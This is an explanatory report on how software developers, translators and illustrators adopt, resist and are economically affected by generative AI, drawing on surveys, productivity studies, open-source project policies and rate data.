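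Programmers' habits around copying probably also help explain why they use AI. They have long published code for others to reuse and pasted each other's answers into their own work, and few sign what they make. Training an AI model on public code fits these customs better than training an image generator on illustrations fits those of illustrators. This is the least certain of the four explanations, because open-source licenses often require credit, which models do not reliably give, and some of the projects that ban AI code cite copyright among their reasons.

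### Pressure from employers

Some of this use is not entirely voluntary. Stack Overflow found that 79% of developers learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills, and explained that everyone is under pressure to "get onboard or get left behind". In its April poll, 50% of senior executives used agents every day, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, who build both an application's interface and the systems behind it. Executives were also much less worried about cost.

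Companies have measured compliance in crude ways. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon had a leaderboard of staff's use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process and customers pay for, but has since scrapped it. Uber used up its AI budget in four months. An engineer whose manager can see such a leaderboard will probably treat it as an order to use AI, and the easiest way to climb it is to use AI where it isn't needed. Few developers have a union contract that could limit this pressure, as screenwriters do.

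Stack Overflow's headline figures don't separate use that employers pushed from use that developers chose. The share of developers with favorable views of AI, 62%, is the better measure of acceptance, and it is well below the share who use AI.

More developers say their work has become less pleasant. In 2026, 33% of Stack Overflow's respondents were unhappy at work, 22% were happy, and the rest were in between, which the company labels "complacent". Stack Overflow blames a year of new technology and market uncertainty, but a question about general happiness can't separate the effect of AI from that of layoffs, pay or a bad manager. The company also notes that developers who once had their pick of jobs now advertise for months that they are looking for one.

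Whether AI caused those layoffs is a separate question. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 through a platform that tracks engineering work. They compared firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, and could not attribute any significant change in employment to the tools. For agents, their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a firm could have lost one engineer in ten because of agents without the study detecting it. The method would also miss across-the-board cuts made in anticipation of AI, since adopters and non-adopters would both have made them.

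Developers therefore have some reason to resist, but most of them like the tool, and with the job market weak, refusing to use it is riskier than it was in 2019.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Developers accept AI assistants partly because they believe the tools save them time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested that belief in the first half of 2025, and the result became one of the most cited findings about AI at work.

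Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer.

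That study was small, its participants knew their code unusually well, and the models they used are now long out of date, so it doesn't show whether AI slows developers in late 2026. It is still useful because it found a gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed. People who review AI code instead of writing their own may find the work easier and mistake that for speed.

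METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and the problems it ran into are evidence about developers' acceptance of AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even though the study paid $50 an hour and let them choose their own tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done unaided. Another compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

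Fifty-seven developers completed all or part of METR's experiment, on more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) did not say how many others declined. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which must have put some people off regardless of AI. Some press reports, including The Next Web's, wrongly said that developers had refused outright and that METR had been unable to repeat its study.

The raw results pointed towards a speedup. AI cut the time of the ten developers who returned from the first study by an estimated 18%, with a margin of error from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, again with a range that includes no effect. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI had dropped out. It believes that developers were getting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before,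 but cannot say how much more.

Developers give much larger numbers when asked directly. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, about a quarter of them software engineers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do low-value work, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data that needed one chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave lower estimates than any other group. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. The choice was hypothetical and the answers varied widely, so this mostly confirms that many of these people would hate to lose the tools.

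By late 2026, METR was comparing AI tools with one another. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting an AI model and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, making it roughly 1.8 times as fast on that task. The pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI.

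Faster developers do not necessarily make a company faster, and the study of 718 firms suggests why. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and sent 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work barely changed, and Chen and Stratton rule out a rise above 12%. Reviewers took longer, left more comments, and sent back a larger share of the changes. Engineers who used agents saved time, but their colleagues spent more time reviewing the results.

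### Maintainers who refuse AI code

That shift of work onto the reviewer explains most of the organized resistance to AI among developers, which comes from open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse an open-source project's code, or propose a change to it by sending a "pull request". The project's maintainers, often volunteers, read each proposal and decide whether to merge it. Before AI, the effort of writing a plausible change limited how many arrived. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer who told colleagues that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code".

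The shift in balance can be extreme. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, which runs a large part of the world's web servers, submitted a change of 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition asking the project to ban AI-assisted contributions. The committee member presumably knew the code, whereas maintainers elsewhere complain mostly about strangers whose submissions look fine but turn out to be worthless. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much of the software that runs cloud services, adds that thoughtful contributors are also affected because they wait in the same queue.

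Godot, a free game engine, has set out the maintainers' case in the most detail. Its project leaders were already short of qualified reviewers when AI increased the number of pull requests. Godot (2026) then announced a policy that bars autonomous agents and any substantial AI-written code. Contributors may use AI for menial tasks, such as completing a line of code, if they disclose it. People with three or fewer accepted changes will need permission before attempting a new feature. Contributors may not use AI to write messages to maintainers, but they may machine-translate their own words.

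Godot's leaders give a reason besides workload. Reviewing is tedious, and volunteers put up with it partly because their comments teach newcomers who may become maintainers. When a newcomer passes the comments to a chatbot, the reviewer isn't teaching anyone. Pull requests are one way people start contributing to open source, and AI can increase the number of submissions while fewer people learn from them.

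Other projects object on principle. Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of Linux, was an early example. In April 2024 its council voted unanimously to forbid any content made with the help of AI language tools (Górny 2024, *AI policy approved*). The council left room to reconsider if someone could show that a tool raised no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* lists Michał Górny's own objections, which included AI companies' indifference to copyright, wasted energy and the dismissal of IT workers. The last is a labor grievance that a union might also raise. The programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp also refuse all AI contributions.

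Bans on AI-written code get a lot of attention but are fairly rare. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and added 36 well-known projects and organizations. Of the 281 policies they found on AI contributions, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% (42 policies) forbid it. Only about one popular project in eight had a policy they could find, so the bans cover around 2% of the projects and organizations they examined. An earlier, smaller count by the same group found 78% of policies permissive, so popular projects as a whole do not seem to be turning against AI.

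Projects that permit AI usually set a condition much like the one in the Stack Overflow survey. Two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, which generally means that contributors must understand, test and be able to explain what they send. About half require them to disclose AI use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that publishes its own software tools, accepts AI-assisted code on these terms but calls it "exhausting to review" for small teams. The developers of Vector, a tool for handling system logs, encourage contributors to use AI for code but ask them to keep discussions human. Across all 281 policies, twice as many forbid AI in messages as allow it.

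The bans began in operating systems and other low-level software, where mistakes are serious and reviewers are scarce, according to *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a survey of 86 organizations by RedMonk, a firm that studies developers. The bans have since spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. Most of the policies RedMonk read emphasize quality and reviewers' time more than copyright.

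A ban on AI code is hard to enforce because good AI code looks like any other good code, so maintainers depend largely on contributors' honesty. They can still act on suspicion. Nearly half the countermeasures that Hora and colleagues recorded were threats to close poor submissions with little or no review, and a fifth were threats to ban the sender. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, keeps a public list of offenders that other projects can consult. PocketBase, a small database program, temporarily stopped accepting any changes from outsiders, including those written by hand.

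Maintainers could do all this without a union, a strike or a lawsuit because nothing enters their project unless they approve it. Their dispute is also with other programmers rather than an employer, and many of them use AI for their own work. Reviewing has grown similarly for engineers in companies, judging by the 718 firms, but it is part of their paid job, and their managers often want more AI code. A Godot volunteer can close a pull request because a machine wrote it, while a salaried engineer who tried that would have to explain it to the manager who paid for the agent.

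## Translators: daily use, lower rates and little bargaining power

Freelance translators often receive a machine-translated draft from the client, along with a rate that already assumes the draft is good. A software developer, by contrast, can ignore a coding assistant's bad suggestion and still earn the same salary. Many freelancers get their work through agencies, which take orders from companies, find a translator for each language and keep part of the fee. Translators had used software for decades before ChatGPT appeared, and their dispute over AI largely continues an older one about who benefits when a machine does part of the work.

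### From translation memory to language models

Translation memory was the first of these tools to spread widely. It stores each finished sentence beside its original and, when a similar sentence turns up in a later job, offers the old translation rather than producing a new one. Programs built around it, known as computer-assisted translation or CAT tools, became common in the 1990s. They suit manuals and contracts, which contain a lot of repeated text, and agencies came to pay less for the repeated parts. If 2,000 of a manual's 10,000 words match last year's edition, the agency may pay only a fraction of the usual rate for those 2,000.

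Machine translation also drafts sentences that nobody has translated before. Older statistical systems assembled them from short phrases, often too clumsily to be worth correcting. Neural systems process the whole sentence and generate a translation word by word, which makes the output far more fluent. Google moved its translation service to a neural system in 2016, and post-editing became common from about then, according to *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar et al., 2025). But a fluent translation may still omit a "not", so a careful post-editor has to read the original closely.

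Translators can also tell language models such as those behind ChatGPT to follow a client's glossary, address the reader formally or redo a paragraph. Mao and Zheng (2026) interviewed 41 translators, 39 of them Chinese, for *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?* They found that instructing the model gave translators more control than ordinary post-editing, because the translators shaped the draft themselves. About half found the drafts easier to revise than those of older systems. But clients can use the same models, and some conclude that they no longer need a translator.

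### What post-editing pays

Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025) is one of the few sources that give rates for both translation and post-editing. It covered 176 freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024. For work from English into French, agencies paid an average of €0.09 per word of the original for translation and €0.05 for post-editing. Each average comes from only twelve translators.

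A reasonable starting point for daily output is 2,500 words, which a Japanese freelancer uses in a hypothetical example in the blog post *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？* [Translating cheaply and in bulk with AI. Is that how translators will survive?] (翻訳個人事業主の仕事, 2026). At that pace, a Belgian translator working from scratch earns €225 a day. Her earnings from post-editing depend on how much faster she works.

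| Speed compared with translating from scratch | Words post-edited per day | Earnings at €0.05 a word | Change from €225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 2,500 | €125 | −44% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 3,750 | €187.50 | −17% |
| 1.8 times as fast | 4,500 | €225 | None |
| Twice as fast | 5,000 | €250 | +11% |

To keep her hourly income, she would have to work 1.8 times as fast, which is the translation rate divided by the post-editing rate (0.09 ÷ 0.05). Over an eight-hour day, she would have about six seconds per word instead of eleven and a half to read the original, compare the draft, look up terms and make corrections. Across all language pairs, Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, so translators had to work about 1.7 times as fast to earn the same.

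Even a translator who doubles her speed, from 2,500 to 5,000 words a day, keeps little of the gain. The agency pays her €250 for 5,000 words that would have cost it €450 before. She earns €25 more a day, while the agency and its client save €200. She also needs twice as many words to translate, at a time when many translators say they are getting fewer.

In the Japanese blogger's more optimistic example, output doubles while the rate falls by 30%, so income rises by 40%. The blogger, who uses AI for research and for trying out wordings, doubts this would last, because every other translator, agency and client can buy the same tools. Once everyone works faster, buyers who see no difference in quality will choose on price.

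Discounts can raise the required speed further. Belgian freelancers reported CAT discounts in 81% of their post-editing arrangements with agencies and 72% of their translation arrangements (Girletti and Lefer, 2025, *Lost in compensation*). If an agency took another 10% off the post-editing job alone, the translator in the example would have to work twice as fast to stay at €225.

Of the 81 Belgian translators who gave an opinion, 59 considered an hourly rate the most suitable way to charge for post-editing, but agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 arrangements described. Drafts vary widely in quality, and a word rate leaves the translator unpaid for the extra time that a bad draft takes, which an hourly rate would cover.

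Swiss freelancers who post-edit for their own clients mostly charge by the hour. They charged an average of 94 Swiss francs, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising another person's translation. Only 25 people gave the post-editing figure, and Switzerland is expensive, but the comparison suggests that the low pay in Belgium comes from the agency market at least as much as from the work itself.

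### How many translators work this way

Estimates of how many translators use machines vary widely. China's 2026 industry report found that 99.1% of professional translators worked with machines, according to *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), an article about whether AI is taking translators' livelihoods. Translation companies there delivered about 40% of jobs as post-edited machine output and nearly 30% by purely technical means. By contrast, *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 32 British freelancers in which 41% used machine translation. The Chinese figure probably includes much lighter use than post-editing whole documents, and the British sample is too small to represent the country's freelancers reliably.

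A better British source is the survey that Sakamoto and colleagues ran for the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a professional association, in August and September 2024. They invited all 2,762 members and analyzed 381 responses. Post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average, though a third did none and 18% said it was more than half of their work. Respondents were 54 years old on average and had an average of 20 years of experience, so many probably had enough regular clients to turn post-editing down.

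Before ChatGPT appeared, French translators often turned down post-editing. In a 2022 survey by their national association, 57% said they refused it because they found it dull or badly paid. Since then, some freelancers have found that little else is on offer. ProZ is a website where freelancers look for work. In a discussion of its *Poll* (2026) on satisfaction with income, one translator wrote in July that most requests were now for post-editing. An English-to-French translator reported there that monthly income had dropped by 67% to 75% since January.

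### What Quebec's translators said

One of the most recent detailed surveys comes from Quebec, where a professional order certifies translators, terminologists and interpreters. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed the order's roughly 2,750 members in late 2025. They received 175 complete responses, or about 6% of the membership, along with some partial ones. Most respondents were experienced and independent, and nearly half had worked as translators for at least 21 years.

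The translators surveyed were less hostile to AI translation tools than the state of the market might suggest. About a fifth were negative, a larger share were positive and 44% were in the middle. Bowker and Rodrigues describe this middle group as having mixed feelings, but the option on the questionnaire was "Neutral", which would cover both translators who like the speed but hate the rates and those with no strong opinion.

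Most respondents agreed that AI had affected their work, most commonly "quite a lot". Many believed that it had reduced the amount of work available, and respondents generally saw their own work moving from translation to post-editing. Asked whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% said yes, 52.8% said no and 17.8% were undecided. Only a fifth had a negative opinion of the tools, so some of those considering leaving did not, and they may have seen no future in the job because the tools work well.

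The survey missed translators who had already quit and let their membership lapse. It may also have attracted worried freelancers, which Bowker and Rodrigues suspect is true of all such surveys. Figures from other countries on leaving the profession give some context, but they are based on different questions.

| Survey | Year of survey | Respondents | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| French translators' association | 2022 | Not stated | 9% considering a new career, and another 15% planning to make translation a smaller part of their work |
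| UK institute (ITI) | 2024 | 381 | 66% intend to stay at least five years |
| European Language Industry Survey | 2025 | 654 freelancers | 23% considering leaving |
| Quebec | 2025 | 175 complete responses | 29.4% considering leaving because of AI |

Quebec translators are also more likely than Europeans to be generalists. Over half did some general translation, which AI handles best, while about three-quarters of Belgian and Swiss respondents called themselves specialists. The federal Translation Bureau, the main employer of translators in Canada, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030, so freelancers may soon have more competition.

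Bowker and Rodrigues also asked whether AI had changed translators' willingness to supervise students. Of the 48 respondents who might take on a student, nearly half were markedly reluctant. That is only about two dozen people, but their reluctance matters because Quebec requires a work placement in the degrees that lead to certification. Beginners used to practice on simple texts that clients now give to AI, and a student may do worse than the software at first. A shortage of placements would eventually leave fewer people who can check machine output.

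The 2026 European Language Industry Survey, an annual study of translators and language companies, found a similar hint of reluctance to accept interns, but not yet enough data to call it a trend. It also recorded growth in entertainment, arts and culture, a field in which fewer than 30% of the Quebec respondents specialize. The survey advises translators who are losing general work to specialize in areas where AI models have less text to learn from.

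### Enjoying the work but not the post-editing

British translators like their profession much more than they like post-editing. ITI members scored 3.58 out of 5 on an overall measure of working life, slightly above British academics at 3.43, and did better on stress and work-life balance. But their average response to "I enjoy doing post-editing work" was 2.36, where 3 is neutral. Just over a quarter felt fairly paid, and about half felt they weren't.

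The translators scored furthest below academics on control at work, at 2.91 compared with 3.45. This is surprising for people who choose their own hours. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that freelancers have too little power over how clients arrange the work, including whether it starts from a machine draft.

Members who did more post-editing felt more positive about translation technology, but they also reported less control, lower wellbeing, poorer relations with clients and less use of their skills. The survey can't establish that post-editing caused these problems, because a translator who has lost good clients may accept more post-editing and would probably be unhappier anyway. Willingness to post-edit declined among people with more than ten years' experience, who had learned the job before neural systems arrived.

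Enjoying work in general was related to an intention to stay in the profession, but enjoying post-editing was not. Agencies might therefore keep few extra translators by making post-editing more pleasant. Of the 212 people who wrote comments, 78 complained of too little work. Some were considering new occupations, including analyzing language for AI developers.

### Jobs and orders lost

In the 2024 language industry survey, which drew 919 freelancers from 49 countries, European freelancers reported a general fall in both prices and work for the first time. A year later, fewer than half saw translation as a viable long-term career, according to Girletti and Lefer. Confidence fell fastest among people with less than two years' experience, from 69% to 41% in one year. Results were more positive in another 2024 survey, of 600 respondents, mostly freelancers. About 70% said their rates had risen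 or held steady, and 35.5% had less work. Steady rates can still mean a loss after inflation, but the difference between the surveys shows how much the results depend on who responds.

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, ran a survey on generative AI early in 2024. Among translators, 36% said they had already lost work to it and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. The 787 respondents also included writers and illustrators, so the 36% is based on far fewer people. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) incorrectly describes all 787 as translators.

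The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes studied how machine translation affected translator jobs in the United States by comparing local labor markets where people used Google Translate more with those where they used it less. For each additional percentage point of use, growth in translator employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower. Extending this to the whole country, they estimated in 2025 that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

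The estimate measures growth that did not happen, so it could be correct even if translator employment rose throughout that period. It assumes that heavy-use areas did not differ in other ways that held back hiring. Local comparisons are also poorly suited to translation, since a client in Ohio can hire a freelancer in Argentina. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the figure mainly reflects the effect of Google Translate, and the effect of language models could be larger.

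*AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a feature by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, follows four translators. Anna, who runs a small translation company, charged 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end work in 2017, while common rates are now 150 to 200. The comparison overstates the fall because it compares premium work with ordinary work. But agencies have been cutting rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time since 2024, and some now offer 30 or 40 yuan for checking an AI draft. The feature also describes beginners who can't get work without experience, and so can't gain any.

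### Why individual refusal rarely changes the terms

A translator who dislikes an agency's post-editing rate can decline the job, but agencies work with many freelancers in different countries and can offer it to someone else within the hour. Swiss translators complained repeatedly about colleagues abroad who work for less. Freelancers also rarely meet each other or the final client, who may not know who did the translation or how.

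Agencies stand between translators and the people who benefit from good translations. In Belgium, 80% of the freelancers who gave details of their post-editing did it for agencies and only 16% for direct clients. Two-thirds of those who translated for direct clients were satisfied with the income from that work, compared with a third of those who translated for agencies and 21% of those who post-edited for them. British translators with more direct clients reported more control and fairer pay. However, finding direct clients takes time and sales skills, and many freelancers in the European survey wanted more of them but had failed to get them.

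Half of the agencies in the 2025 European survey said AI had hurt their business, because clients sent out less work or pushed down post-editing rates. An agency that paid its translators more might lose orders to a cheaper competitor, so freelancers who won higher pay from one agency could end up with less work. Freelancers would also struggle to demand higher pay across the industry, because their legal right to negotiate together is uncertain.

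Screenwriters benefit when AI-generated text must be disclosed because their contract protects their fee, but the same disclosure can lower a translator's fee. One person Mao and Zheng interviewed had a client who asked about AI use and then cut the pay. Without a guaranteed minimum fee, translators who use AI have a reason to keep quiet about it, and clients have a reason to suspect that all translators use it.

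Translators' associations have mostly responded by helping individuals. The UK institute runs wellbeing workshops, and the Quebec order offers training and networking. The Belgian Chamber of Translators and Interpreters acted more collectively by distributing the survey on rates and presenting the results to its members and others. Its president described the findings as evidence for future advocacy. Academics can publish what individual translators charge with less legal risk than an association would face for recommending a price, and a freelancer who knows that others get €0.09 can use that figure in negotiations.

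Salaried language workers have more formal protection, but it doesn't guarantee better conditions. The union for the Canadian Translation Bureau's staff condemned the planned cuts as reckless. Employees of LanguageLine Solutions, an American interpreting company, report heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout as the company brings in AI (Thompson, 2026, *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*).

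### The campaigns over books

Book translators have protested more visibly than most commercial translators. A book usually has a named translator, and readers and authors may care who it is, so a campaign can embarrass a publisher more easily than it can embarrass a washing machine manufacturer over its manuals. Many literary translators also see their work as closer to writing than to a language service.

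Publishers first used AI translation for the books they considered least literary. In November 2024 the Dutch company Veen Bosch & Keuning confirmed that it would use AI to translate a few commercial novels into English, with the authors' consent and human editing. A larger dispute began in France in late 2025. The literary translators' association, ATLF, and En chair et en os ("in flesh and blood"), a collective that campaigns for human translation, accused Harlequin France of dropping dozens of translators of its romance novels. They said the publisher was turning to a contractor that has freelancers correct machine translations.

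HarperCollins France, which owns the imprint, answered that it was running tests and did not use AI alone to translate any Harlequin series. It cited falling sales and the need to keep the books cheap. The denial doesn't really address the complaint, since the translators objected to losing their contracts to post-editing, which by definition involves a human. Harlequin's translators were freelancers hired one book at a time, so the publisher could end the relationship by not offering another book. Once it did, they had no work to withhold.

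The campaigners can still appeal to readers, authors and public funders. Authors can refuse machine translation in their contracts, and they are in a stronger position than translators because publishers need their permission. Chinese publishers may also be more cautious than romance publishers. The translation dean 樊 interviewed said no reputable publisher there would print an unedited machine translation, though that would still allow plenty of post-editing.

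Translators Against the Machine, a project cited in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, collects accounts from people whose work AI has affected. Their opinions of the technology vary, but many believe clients use it to pay them less. Screenwriters also disagreed about chatbots, but they could all support a shared contract, which translators don't have.

### Translators who gain from AI

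Some translators are doing well. In ProZ's *Poll* (2026) about income so far that year, one participant reported earning 5% to 10% more every year for about a decade, even with AI. Anna's company, which lost half its revenue in the pandemic, has recovered to 600,000 or 700,000 yuan a year by concentrating on medicine. She sees AI as a way to work more efficiently, but much of her income now comes from interpreting at confidential or specialized meetings, which AI can't yet take over, so her success is weak evidence that post-editing is profitable.

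Several of Mao and Zheng's interviewees also described gains. One had added new language pairs by post-editing AI drafts, and a manager in video game translation had automated drafting, review and revision. Some thought of themselves as translators "with wings", while beginners were more likely to choose descriptions such as "word babysitters". Of the 41 interviewees, 63.4% said AI had barely disturbed their professional identity, although just over half had seen lower rates, tighter deadlines or less work.

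Mao and Zheng analyzed questionnaires from 268 translators who used generative AI. Those who rated themselves as more skilled with it, including at judging its output, reported less job dissatisfaction caused by AI. They were also less worried about status when they relied on AI for difficult tasks. Earlier studies cited by Mao and Zheng found that translators who were confident in their expertise were more willing to adopt AI. These findings fit the idea that people who can tell a good translation from a bad one feel less threatened by a tool whose output varies in quality.

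But the effects were small. The statistical model accounted for 8.5% of the differences in job dissatisfaction and 1.6% of those in perceived loss of status. The analysis left out 84 people who didn't use generative AI, some of whom avoided it because of confidentiality or ethical objections, so it can't show how training would affect the most reluctant translators. Experienced translators worried less about status when AI took over more of the workload, but more when it seemed to add value of its own.

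Cause and effect may also run the other way. A medical translator with steady work from hospitals has good reason to feel competent and can experiment with AI on her own terms. A generalist who learns to write excellent prompts may become just as confident with the software, but her agency will still offer her €0.05 a word.

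## Illustrators: refusal, lawsuits and lost commissions

Translation agencies usually still pay someone to correct a machine draft, but a client who generates a picture may pay nobody, because the client can judge it at a glance and use it as it is. A bakery owner who generates a drawing of a loaf may miss a muddled composition that an illustrator would spot, but if her customers will miss it too, she has little reason to pay for a better drawing.

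Developers are comfortable with AI partly because its output is easy to check and they do the checking themselves. In illustration, the client can check the output, which removes one reason to hire a professional.

Illustrators also object to how AI companies built the tools. The companies trained image generators on huge numbers of pictures from the web, including portfolios that illustrators had put online to attract clients, without asking or paying the illustrators.

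### How an artist's name produces a style

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, in 2022. The developers trained the model on billions of web pictures, each paired with the text that appeared beside it. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove the noise, using the text as a clue. Over many repetitions, it links words to the visual features that tend to accompany them, such as "beach" to sand and a horizon. If enough captions contain an artist's name, the model links the name to that artist's colors, brushwork and favorite subjects.

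An image model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt. An artist's name in the prompt pushes each step towards features of that artist's work. The result usually isn't a copy of any one picture, which weakens the artist's legal position, because copyright protects particular works and not a style. Illustrators have a better claim over the copying that companies did to train the models.

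In 2022, the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, became one of the most popular in prompts for AI image generators. He worried that imitations would make his own work hard to find online. Some image services now block prompts that name living artists, but users can still describe the style in other words or fine-tune an openly available model on a few dozen of the artist's pictures.

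A style takes years to develop and is often why a client hires a particular illustrator, whereas few clients hire a programmer for a personal way of writing code. Imitating an illustrator's style therefore threatens both her income and her claim to have made something recognizably her own. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the art director Amber Day describes clients who now care more about message and voice than drawing style, because styles are so easy to replicate.

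### Lost commissions

The newest figures come from a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body. Of the respondents, 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months, and at least a tenth had lost more than half of that income. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* reported that AI was also changing how clients price and organize commissions. The figures on lost work and income come from a summary of that article in the Chinese newspaper Beijing News.

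Of the illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, over half put it at £2,500 or more in the past year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the others.

Some of the work that remains resembles post-editing. Of the respondents, 62% had found AI images in briefs or reference boards, and 36% had been asked by clients to copy, alter or redraw one. Comics artists get such requests too, as Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. About three in ten respondents had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had faced shorter deadlines. An illustrator asked to "clean up" an AI picture has to argue for the full price alone, whereas a screenwriter given an AI draft is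 owed the fee for an original script.

The rise from 32% to 46% needs careful interpretation. The question seems to have covered any work ever lost to AI, so the figure for the same group of people could only go up. The Association of Illustrators also recruited respondents openly. Its invitation to the survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, asked people to share the questionnaire and said the association would use the answers for campaigning. It also asked to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to reply. On the other hand, illustrators can report only the losses they know about, and they wouldn't know about a bakery that used AI without ever contacting an illustrator.

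Other surveys of people who make images for a living produce quite different figures. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey by the Association of Photographers in Britain, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* covers one by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of artists who mostly live in the United States, Europe or Canada. Publishers Weekly reported figures for illustrators in the Society of Authors, whose 2024 survey also asked about lost work.

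| Respondents | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrators in the Society of Authors | Early 2024 | A quarter had lost work to AI |
| 378 professional visual artists | October 2025 to January 2026 | 54% said AI had reduced their income |
| Illustrators in the Society of Authors | Published January 2026 | 37% said AI had reduced their earnings; 26% reported canceled or redirected commissions |
| About 600 British photographers | Published January 2026 | 58% had lost work to AI |
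| About 300 Japanese illustrators, designers and other visual creators | March to April 2026 | 22% said AI had reduced their income in the past year |
| 549 British illustrators | 2026 | 46% had lost work because a client chose AI |

The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Losing one commission is common and does not always lower a year's income. The photographers, 58% of whom had lost work, reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year, although their commissions had fallen. The Japanese figure of 22% includes only people whose income fell because of AI within a single year, so it is probably a stricter measure than the British 46%.

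AI is also only one of the pressures on illustrators' pay. The Association of Illustrators warned against blaming AI for all of the losses, because the economy was weak and clients had been squeezing creative budgets for years. One illustrator told Creative Boom that covers paid about £450 fifteen years ago and now sometimes pay £350, and others mentioned magazines that had closed and agencies that had lost contracts. *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026) surveyed 380 illustrators, and only 21% felt fairly paid. Around 60% said AI had affected their work or income in the past year, according to a summary by the design company ZURB, and a third of those called the effect significant.

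### What happened to demand for images

Surveys can't show what illustrators would have earned without AI, so economists have tried to estimate it from freelance platforms, where clients post jobs in public. They compare jobs that image generators can do with jobs they can't, before and after the generators appeared. If postings for both kinds of job had followed the same trend and only postings for image jobs then fall, the gap is an estimate of the generators' effect.

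Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that job posts for image creation fell by 17%, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which summarizes research on online labor markets. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes double-digit falls in graphic design and 3D modeling, probably from the same data. Hui and colleagues (2024) tracked individual freelancers on the platform Upwork and found that those in image-related occupations lost both jobs and earnings. Highly rated freelancers lost out as well.

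An earlier study, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), compared image-related jobs with others on a freelance platform and concluded that image generators were not yet powerful enough to influence a wide range of jobs. The tools improved quickly, so this finding is consistent with a larger effect later.

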